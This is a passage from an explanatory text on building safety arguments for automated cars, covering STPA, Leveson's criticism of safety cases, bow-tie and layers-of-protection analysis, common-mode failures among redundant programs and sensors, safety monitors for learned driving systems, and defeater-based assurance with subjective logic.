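Monkhouse turned the results into a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. It covers only shared control, meaning the parts of driving that the car and the driver divide between them. The top goal is that the system avoids accidents caused by shared control. Three goals support it:

- The STPA method finds all the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that shared control can cause.
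- The safety requirements mitigate all the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that the analysts identified.
- Shared control is safe, given that engineers have tested it in the scenarios known to be hazardous.

In the handover example, the constraint on steering goes under the goal about requirements, and the simulations and driver trials go under the goal about testing. A reviewer can start from the trial results and follow the links up to the hazard, or start from the hazard and check that some requirement addresses it. This is better than a general claim that the car has a driver-monitoring system, because each requirement has a stated reason.

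The goal of finding everything is the hardest to support, because the tests come from the same list of scenarios. The entries also need to be checked for consistency. Monkhouse's table of causes describes the missing request to the driver as a failure to respond to conditions that limit the sensors, but her catalogue of scenarios describes it as a failure to respond to a closed lane. These different situations may need different controls, so a reviewer would have to check whether the analysis covers both.

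In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) suggests a way to keep this weakness visible by separating risk arguments, which are about the system and how it controls a hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk argument. By this distinction, the claim that STPA finds every scenario belongs in a confidence argument because it is about a method. Evidence for it could include the analysts' experience, a second team's independent analysis and a record of the scenarios that turned up late. None of these can establish that STPA finds every scenario, so it would be more honest to claim that the analysts have found enough scenarios for the remaining risk to be tolerable.

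Monkhouse tried the method on several driving systems. She analysed most of them herself and worked on a highly automated one with engineers from Oxbotica, a British self-driving software company. She calls the result a proof of concept and says it needs further evaluation before practitioners can rely on it as an engineering tool.

### Beyond the car and its driver

STAMP arranges control loops in a hierarchy, with each level imposing constraints on the one below. Burton and McDermid think this suits the links between regulators, companies and vehicles well, but they object that the STPA studies of automated driving that they know of leave out management and governance. Leveson has used STAMP to cover these outside driving, for example to analyse the management of the space shuttle programme after the loss of Columbia.

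The same analysis applies one level up in the handover example, with the regulator as the controller and the carmaker as the process. The regulator's command is the minimum handover time, and its feedback is the carmaker's incident reports. An unsafe control action would be leaving the time unchanged after drivers have grown slower to respond. One causal scenario is that carmakers report crashes but not near misses, so the regulator's picture of drivers is two years out of date. The resulting constraint might be that carmakers must report every handover that ends in an emergency stop. The evidence would be the reports themselves and audits showing that they are complete.

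This kind of analysis needs information that a carmaker's engineers may not have, and the people paying for it may not welcome its conclusions. Burton and McDermid add a more basic limit, that analysts can find only the failures their model of the system can represent. If the model leaves out the road operator, the analysts will not discover that the operator failed to tell the map supplier about a closed lane.

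Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, first describe the tasks people and machines perform and how each one normally varies. They then look at how the tasks depend on one another, for instance through timing, shared resources or one task's output becoming another's input. Suppose light rain slightly delays a car's request for the driver to take over, the driver takes a second longer than usual to look up, and the lorry ahead brakes a little harder than most. The driver could cope with any one of these ordinary variations, but together they cause a crash.

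STPA could describe the same crash as a request that came too late, but an analyst who judged each delay acceptable by itself might not look for the combination. In a safety case, using FRAM could lead to claims about margins, such as that the handover time is long enough for several slow responses at once. The wider programme behind FRAM, which Hollnagel calls Safety-II, puts more weight on learning from work that goes well. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and Hollnagel's account of traditional safety engineering a straw man. Their dispute is about where to put safety effort in general, so a team could use FRAM to look for combinations without siding with Hollnagel.

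### Comparisons with fault trees

Leveson says that STPA has found many more potential problems than fault trees on very complex systems. One of her examples is an assessment of a new American missile defence system, which looked for ways the system could launch a missile by accident. The analysts found so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from cases the software did not cover or from obscure timing problems. The analysis also found component failures that could cause a launch. Leveson says that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found the scenarios in which no component failed, but the assessment used only STPA, and no second team applied another method for comparison.

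MIT and the Japanese space agency JAXA compared STPA more directly with fault tree analysis, on an unmanned cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. They listed 16 kinds of cause, including component failures, crew mistakes, late activation of a command and wrong instructions from the ground. They divided these into causes that both methods identified and causes that only STPA identified, with no category for causes that only the fault tree identified. That could mean there were none, or that nobody set out to look for them.

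The total also depends on how finely the analysts divide the causes. One kind of feedback accounts for three of the 16 entries, because it could be missing, late or incorrect. STPA's prompts encourage analysts to list these separately, whereas someone drawing a fault tree might put all three in one box labelled "bad feedback". The three entries don't imply that STPA found three times as many dangers, though the longer list may still be more useful to a designer, since late feedback and incorrect feedback need different remedies.

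In a third case, from air traffic control, experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked a new standard, supported by an analysis using fault trees and event trees. In *NYTimes*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) reports that her project easily found important cases that had been missed, and that the standard's analysts had not even identified the component failures correctly. This suggests that they had used the older methods badly, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from STPA and how much from a more careful team.

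All three examples come from the inventor of the method, who had an incentive to choose projects where it did well. A fairer test would compare teams working on the same design, as with the Safer Complex Systems guide-words, and have outsiders judge the findings without knowing which method produced them.

Even a good test of that kind would only measure how well a method finds scenarios. Finding a scenario reduces risk only if someone then changes the design, and the reduction depends on how often the scenario would have happened and how well the change works. If, in a hypothetical case, five in every hundred drivers are not ready when the car starts a handover, and the monitoring system wrongly passes one in fifty of those, then one handover in a thousand goes to an unready driver. STPA identifies this route to a crash and suggests the constraint that should block it, but provides neither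 figure. Without them, a safety case can include the claim that the constraint addresses the risk, but not an estimate of how much.

Leveson would not see this as much of a loss. She complained that the probabilities in the air traffic analysis, especially those for human behaviour, came "from thin air". Inventing a figure is worse than admitting there isn't one, but a carmaker could measure the one-in-fifty figure in driver trials.

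### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Monkhouse put the results of STPA, Leveson's method, into a safety case, a format that Leveson distrusts. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that starting from this conclusion invites confirmation bias, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Engineers asked to show that a car is safe will concentrate on the tests it passed. Leveson adds that people can always produce such an argument, whether or not the system is safe, and concludes that certification should not rest on one. She prefers rules like the American military standard MIL-STD-882, which lists safety tasks, including hazard analysis, and requires a plan for carrying them out.

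Leveson's best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. She reads the official inquiry as placing the main responsibility on the use of safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the inquiry's report, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. But, as Hawkins points out, he also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper care, so he was criticizing how they did the work.

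Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case rules for Britain's offshore oil industry, wrote a reply to Leveson's paper. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on challenging what companies submit. He disputes her statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, saying that she gave no source for it and that the published North Sea figures do not support it. He also cites a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. However, that review examined perceived benefits, so it is mostly evidence about what people in the industry thought.

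Leveson answers that a regulator's challenge will not help if the underlying analysis is inadequate, and that reviewers suffer from confirmation bias too. Her example is the air traffic standard, which a long list of experts had approved. This seems right, but the objection applies equally to a regulator checking that a company has completed the tasks in MIL-STD-882, because a company can complete them with a poor hazard analysis.

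Other defenders think that a written argument makes the bias easier to catch. *Measurement + Control*, a 2013 post to the same mailing list, argues that any demonstration of safety invites confirmation bias and that stating the reasons openly helps to combat it. The post acknowledges that engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, and that dismissing each such case as a misuse of the method becomes less convincing every time. In another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer describes preparing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An accident inquiry had recommended the device, and the engineer expected to show that it made the train safer. The evidence instead showed that it increased the risk and that removing or disabling it would be safer. This example shows that writing a safety case can expose a harmful control, though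 not how often engineers follow the evidence this way.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend the practice. They reject the criticism that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible and say the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is poor. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is also poor, so safety cases should be compared with whatever would replace them. Hawkins has since proposed that safety case writers look for challenges to each level of the argument before building the next. For the handover claim, a carmaker could also let someone outside the company choose the drivers and conditions for the trials, and report every failed handover as well as the successful ones.

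## Arguing that several independent barriers reduce risk

STPA can identify how a car might crash, but it doesn't estimate how often that will happen. Engineers in process safety, which deals with chemical plants and refineries, estimate how often accidents will happen by dividing the protection into barriers. A barrier is a control, or a group of controls, that can interrupt a chain of events before it does harm. The engineers argue for each barrier separately, estimate how often it fails when needed, and multiply the estimates. Aviation engineers argue in a similar way. Multiplying the estimates can make a few modestly reliable barriers look extremely safe together, but it is only correct if the barriers fail independently.

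### Bow ties and layers of protection

A bow-tie diagram has a "top event" in the middle, the moment when people or machines lose control of a hazard but nobody has been hurt yet. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers stand between the threats and the top event, and recovery barriers between the top event and the consequences.

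For the red X problem, the top event might be an automated car entering a closed lane. One threat is a map that does not show the closure, and one consequence is a collision with a stopped lorry. Roadside equipment that directs cars into an open lane and a camera that reads the sign are prevention barriers, while emergency braking is a recovery barrier.

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) puts figures on one line of such a diagram. Analysts start with how often the threat occurs and multiply by each barrier's probability of failure on demand, the share of times it fails when needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car comes to an unmapped lane closure ten times a year and always finds a stopped vehicle in the lane. If the roadside equipment fails one time in 100, the camera one time in 100 and the emergency braking one time in ten, the car will collide once in 10,000 years. Analysts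 compare that figure with the tolerable frequency and add barriers if it is too high.

A barrier earns credit in this calculation only if it meets four conditions:

- Specific: Its designers meant it to stop this particular chain of events. Generally careful driving does not count.
- Independent: It works whatever started the chain, and whether or not the other barriers have failed.
- Dependable: Its probability of failure on demand is known and low enough to matter, by convention no more than about one in ten.
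- Auditable: People can inspect and test it, and they keep records showing that it still works.

Under these conditions, neither the emergency braking nor the safety driver in the Tempe crash would have received any credit for reducing risk. A reviewer can check most of the conditions one barrier at a time, but independence is a property of the whole set, so testing a single barrier cannot establish it. If the emergency braking relies on the same camera that reads the red X, mud on the lens disables a barrier on each side of the bow tie.

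### Joining bow ties into a safety architecture

A real safety case needs many bow ties, and they overlap. NASA wanted to fly a fleet of small drones beyond their pilots' sight, over sparsely populated land and in airspace that other aircraft could enter. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside describe the bow ties they drew for the safety case. In one, the top event was a crewed aircraft entering the drones' operating area, and a possible consequence was that the aircraft came too close to a drone. In another, coming too close was the top event and a midair collision was the consequence. Both diagrams included part of the same event chain, with the same three barriers: avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures.

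Engineers who edit bow tie diagrams separately may change a barrier in one and forget to update the others. They may also underestimate the risk, because an event can occur under several hazards and each diagram covers only some of its causes. Denney and colleagues therefore build one connected graph of events and barriers for each hazard, using a common list of events, barriers and controls. They call the whole collection a safety architecture. Each bow tie is then a view of one graph, centred on the event the engineers want to examine.

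Each control in the architecture has a person or system responsible for it and an integrity figure, which reflects how likely the control is to fail dangerously. The engineers calculate the probability of an event by combining the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. For two paths, they add the probabilities and subtract the probability that both occur, which would otherwise be counted twice. The graph also links to written arguments that give the evidence for each barrier and the assumptions behind the figures. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the flights, and Denney and colleagues believe this was the first American approval of its kind.

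Their software warns engineers when the same control appears twice on a path, as the camera does in the red X example, but it cannot detect a shared weakness that nobody has entered. In one of the drone bow ties, Denney and colleagues treat a human observer and a radar as independent surveillance barriers, but both might miss an aircraft flying low behind a hill. The probability of a path is the probability that all its barriers fail together. The separate integrity figures do not determine this, because two barriers that each fail one time in 100 could fail together one time in 100, or never.

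### How varying difficulty changes the sum

Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why we should not expect systems built by separate teams to fail together that rarely.

Their paper is about computer programs. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen program, written to a given specification, fails on it. This measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the programs will receive gives:

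P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than the first term alone implies, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

The same calculation applies to the two sensors if the same pedestrians are hard for both to detect. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are easy to detect, and each sensor misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are partly hidden behind parked vans, and each sensor misses 9.1% of those. Each sensor's average miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. But the rate at which both miss is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.000829, or about 8.3 in 10,000. This is about eight times the rate for independent sensors, which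 is 1 in 10,000. The variance in miss rates between pedestrians accounts for the additional 7.3 in 10,000.

A pedestrian the camera misses is probably one who is hard to detect. Of the pedestrians it misses, 91% are behind vans. The radar therefore misses about one in 12 of these pedestrians, compared with only one in 100 overall.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they tried plausible patterns. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but their model gave a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs in their model, compared with five under independence. They also showed that adding programs makes the vote worse on inputs where more than half of all programs would fail. They warned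 against assuming that very reliable programs must fail independently, because a low average failure rate does not determine how much difficulty varies between inputs.

Deliberately different designs can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

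P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods struggle with the same inputs. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independence. In the pedestrian example, with each sensor still missing one in 100 overall, the result depends on which tenth of pedestrians each finds hard:

| Hard pedestrians | Missed by both sensors, per 10,000 |
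|---|---|
| The same tenth for both sensors | 8.3 |
| A different tenth for each, overlapping only by chance | 1.0 |
| A different tenth for each, with no overlap | 0.19 |

Littlewood reaches a similar conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware that works better in some environments than in others. With forced diversity, he writes, it is "theoretically possible" for components to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. To achieve this, a carmaker's engineers would have to find out which pedestrians the camera misses and choose a second sensor that detects those in particular, rather than just buy one from another supplier.

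### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's assumption that the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, which they estimated was equivalent to about 20 years of use.

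Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code that reworks the figures, about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

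About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its results. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Some parts of the problem were simply harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already debugged.

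The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programming was casual, the programmers were students, the problem was small and the testing was inadequate. A study at UCLA, Avizienis's university, had used a more disciplined process and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

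In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics had done so for 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it too found that the failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

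Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, partly because they claimed so little. They rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently for one problem, and said explicitly that N-version programming might still be useful. In their data, a vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, a substantial gain but far less than independence would have given.

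AI coding agents have since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate these shared failures. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

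Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They call this strong evidence for the technique, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Discarding it would have cut the average to about 173 without voting. Voting protected the system well against one team's unusual mistake but much less well against a mistake that many teams made.

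### Sensors that fail together

A car's sensors can share difficulties, as programmers do. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. Both may therefore miss the same stopped lorry. The framework holds that using different sensor principles usually reduces such common causes of failure but does not eliminate them.

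Strong light is another shared cause. In the simulations in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became significantly more frequent. The tests also showed that redundancy can work in only one direction. The system used the lidar to correct the error when the camera was out of position, and rarely did anything dangerous, but a lidar out of position was among the most dangerous faults tested, so a safety case that counted the two sensors as equal barriers would have been wrong about that system.

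Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that independence is a reasonable assumption when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. The assumption holds less well for calibration faults, which misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor appears to work normally, and for software faults that freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. Inspecting each sensor separately would not reveal either problem.

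Training data can also be a shared cause of failure. If the labellers never marked overturned lorries as obstacles, a camera network and a lidar network trained on their labels may both learn to ignore such lorries. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that two programs fail independently on any given input once its difficulty is fixed. Shared labels can violate this assumption because one labelling mistake can affect both networks, so the variance formula may still understate how often they fail together.

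Engineers can directly measure how often two barriers fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and sorts every labelled object by whether both detectors, only the camera, only the lidar, or neither found it. Suppose the camera misses 500 of 10,000 objects and the lidar misses 400. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 20. If both actually miss 150, multiplying the two miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 7.5.

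The comparison also covers distance, because lidar returns become sparser with range while camera images lose detail at a different rate. This helps identify which objects each sensor has trouble detecting. However, the "neither" group may be undercounted, because it includes only labelled objects, and labellers who work from the same camera and lidar recordings may miss objects that are invisible in both.

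### Monitors and the components they watch

Developers often pair a learned driving system, which is hard to verify, with a simpler safety monitor that brakes when a collision is close. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether developers can safely measure the monitor's coverage (the share of would-be crashes that it prevents) once and keep using that figure as the driving system improves.

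The researchers trained a neural network to drive in a simulated city and saved it at five stages. The monitor was conventional software that used lidar, a different sensor from the network's, so the pair had the diversity that good practice recommends. Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every run with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

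Between the second version and the fifth, the network's own crash rate in normal traffic fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The share of those crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%, so the whole car's crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Further training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could already prevent.

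An engineer who had measured coverage on the second version and applied it to the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions. The true figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

These cars were far worse than anything a company would put on the road, and the monitor could not cause accidents in the simulation, for instance by braking suddenly in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitor also made every version safer than it would have been alone. But people writing a safety case can no longer take for granted that a better driving system makes a safer car, or that a coverage figure measured on one version of the software applies to the next.

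Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse how testing and debugging two redundant programs makes each more reliable but may make them less diverse. The failures that remain may be the ones the programs have in common.

Adding a second monitor may not help much. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a system that uses a camera to guide aircraft to land. One monitor rejected images that looked unlike the training data, and it caught many of the corrupted images that led to errors. Another, aimed at the model's own mistakes, added almost nothing, although a barrier diagram would show it as a second layer of protection. The first monitor also rejected many images that the system could have handled, which made the system less available.

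### When multiplying is justified

Multiplying the barriers' miss rates gives the right answer, whether or not the barriers are independent, if each rate is measured on the demands that the earlier barriers missed. In the pedestrian example, the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and the radar misses one in 12 of those, so the two together miss about 8.3 in 10,000. Using the radar's average miss rate over all pedestrians instead is a mistake.

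Measuring directly how often both sensors miss takes far more trials than testing each one separately. If a sensor detects 300 pedestrians in a row, its developer can claim with about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. Testing the camera and the radar separately in this way takes 600 trials. Showing directly that both miss the same pedestrian less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a joint miss. A developer who runs the 600 trials and multiplies the two miss rates is relying on the assumption of independence in place of the other 29,400 trials. Collecting pedestrians that the camera has missed, from recordings or simulation, and testing the radar on those would take less testing, provided that they resemble the ones the camera will miss on the road.

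A safety case that multiplies the barriers' failure rates should therefore report how often the barriers miss the same hazard, broken down by conditions that make detection hard, such as distance, weather and obstruction. It should also describe the search for shared causes of failure, including power supplies, calibration, training labels, the specification and people, since a remote operator busy with one car cannot act as a barrier for another. The figures should come from the software versions now in use, and someone should be responsible for repeating the measurements after each update. Design experience is a poor substitute for this evidence. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed two decades of work on standard safety designs such as redundancy and monitoring and found a lack of research on how these designs improve claims about the safety of the whole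 system.

A developer without evidence that two barriers fail independently can still set an upper limit on how often both fail, because they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, they both miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100. Multiplying the two rates, which assumes independence, would give one in 10,000.

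## Arguing by testing the doubts about each control

Some safety engineers hold that confidence in a claim about a control should come from answering stated objections to it. They call each objection a defeater, and they expect the safety case to record it with its answer. For example, a reviewer might doubt a camera's measured miss rate because somebody may have labelled the test images wrongly or taken them all in good weather.

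### Assurance 2.0 and similar methods

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a detailed version of this approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They thought existing safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their framework keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of Adelard's notation but sets stricter requirements for the steps between them.

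*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of step an author may take in arguing for a claim: making an abstract claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent or more useful one, splitting it into parts, calculating it from other figures, or tying it to evidence. A "side claim" explains why the step is valid. For example, if the claim is that a car's camera recognises red X signs on the motorway, and the evidence is a test on stored images, the side claim is that those images resemble what the camera will see on the motorway. An author could easily leave this unwritten in an ordinary safety case.

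Some of these justifications apply to many systems, so Bloomfield and Rushby put them into reusable "theories" separate from any one safety case. A theory of random testing, for example, could state when passing a certain number of tests supports a claim about a failure rate. Experts examine the theory once, and the reviewers of each new case only have to check that the theory's conditions hold.

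A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a recording of the car driving under a red X and staying in its lane. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the argument for the claim. For example, if every test image shows a dry road, the claim may still be true, but the test is weak evidence that it holds in the rain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover both kinds in a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems.

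Engineers can answer a defeater by changing the system, finding better evidence or narrowing the claim, for instance to dry weather. They can also leave it unresolved and explicitly accept the remaining doubt. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends countering confirmation bias, Leveson's main complaint about safety cases, by writing counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. The ideal is an "indefeasible" argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. Nobody can be sure what information will turn up, so the practical aim is to leave no known defeater unanswered.

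Since 2021, Goal Structuring Notation has had a "dialectic" extension for drawing such objections. A reviewer can add a goal or a piece of evidence that challenges another part of the diagram, and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. However, a diagram that shows every objection and reply soon becomes hard to read.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, described a related practice in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues. The company's engineers record limitations and counter-arguments in the safety case alongside the supporting reasoning. The paper explains the method but does not include the whole case, so outsiders can examine Waymo's crash record much more easily than its answers to those counter-arguments.

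### How two doubts change a test result

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) quantifies such doubts. In its example, a perception model must be right at least 98% of the time. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 random tests, or 99.5%, which appears to meet the requirement comfortably.

One doubt is whether the labels are correct, because a test can only compare the model's answers with the labels people wrote. Engineers check 1,000 labels and find that 997 are correct. The other doubt is whether the test data represent what the model will meet on the road. The only evidence that they do is a figure of 99.5% from the data's supplier, who does not explain how certain the figure is.

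Subjective logic is a way of combining these judgements. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight successes in ten trials give a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while 800 successes in 1,000 trials give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.002. To turn an opinion into a single estimate, an analyst usually adds half of the uncertainty to the belief.

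If an opinion depends on a source that may be wrong, the analyst multiplies the opinion's belief and disbelief by the belief in the source and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. In the example, the belief is 0.99495 from the tests and 0.99501 from the label check. The published result follows if the supplier's figure is treated as a belief of 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.01, which gives an estimate of 99.5%. The combined belief is then 0.99 × 0.99501 × 0.99495 = 0.9801.

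| Evidence taken into account | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Tests and labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Tests, labels and representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The last column gives the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that the true success rate probably exceeds. The bound stays above the 98% target after the label check but falls below it once the supplier's figure is included.

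The model did pass 39,800 tests, but that result no longer supports the claim that it will be right 98% of the time on the road. The model may still meet the target, and it may even be better than the test suggests, since a wrong label can make a right answer look like a failure. Another million tests on the same data would barely change the lower bound, because almost all the uncertainty now comes from the labels and the supplier. By the same formulas, the belief in representativeness would have to rise from 0.99 to about 0.999 to bring the bound back to 98%.

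Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, did a similar calculation for a network they had trained on German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 roadworks signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample gave a lower bound of 95.6%, and also allowing for errors in the network's own confidence reduced it to 94%. A summary by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where both worked, gives about 95% for the same step, which would matter if the target were 95%. Herd and Burton then varied how much of the specified range of driving conditions the data covered. The lower bound was 91% with 99% coverage and 70% with 90% coverage.

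### Doubts to raise about a control

A perception model only has to be right, whereas a control has to do something about the danger. Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars obey red X signs. A reviewer should raise at least these doubts:

- Does the car detect the closure? Spray, low sun or a tall lorry may hide the sign. The carmaker needs results for those conditions separately, because an average over easy images could hide them.
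- Does it act in time? A car at 70 mph that recognises the sign from 300 metres away has just under ten seconds to find a gap. Trials in heavy traffic would show how often that is enough.
- Is it available? The function may switch itself off when the lens is dirty, or an engineer may have disabled it, like the emergency braking in the Tempe crash. Records from the cars should show how much of the time it was working.
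- Does it leave other controls intact? A sudden lane change may put the car in front of a vehicle whose own emergency braking cannot stop it in time, and drivers who rely on the function may stop looking at the signs.
- Does the evidence still hold after an update? For the monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested, it did not.

Resolving one of these doubts can reopen another. If the carmaker makes the camera more sensitive to detect more signs, the car may also detect closures that do not exist and change lanes unnecessarily.

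In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) work through a similar set of doubts about the claim that a drone's detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air. The drone has to avoid other aircraft without its pilot seeing them. Its system combines radar, a camera and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. In glare or broken cloud, the sensors can disagree, and the system then switches back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

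This happened on 15 of 100 test missions. In two of eight test flights, it delayed the avoidance manoeuvre by more than 1.5 seconds and broke a requirement to act within two seconds of detection. The safety argument relied on the three sensors backing one another up, but when they were badly calibrated, combining them made their shared errors worse. A single investigation therefore raised doubts about detection, timing and the sensors' independence.

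The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it isn't available on every drone. It also doesn't address radar clutter, which the card lists as another cause. Gohar and colleagues leave the defeater open and note that the drone may still miss an aircraft. This is more useful to a reviewer than marking the problem as solved.

They also found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to test. Their card therefore has fields for the trigger, the part affected, the people who found the problem, the remedy and the risk that remains. They have tried the cards on two main cases but have not yet studied how other engineers use them.

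### Defeaters in published safety cases

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, had earlier searched 20 years of research for defeaters that people had written down. They often found partial safety cases that had none. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. The examples here are theirs, in plainer words.

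| Category | Example of a doubt about a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights are too little evidence that the battery will last eight minutes |
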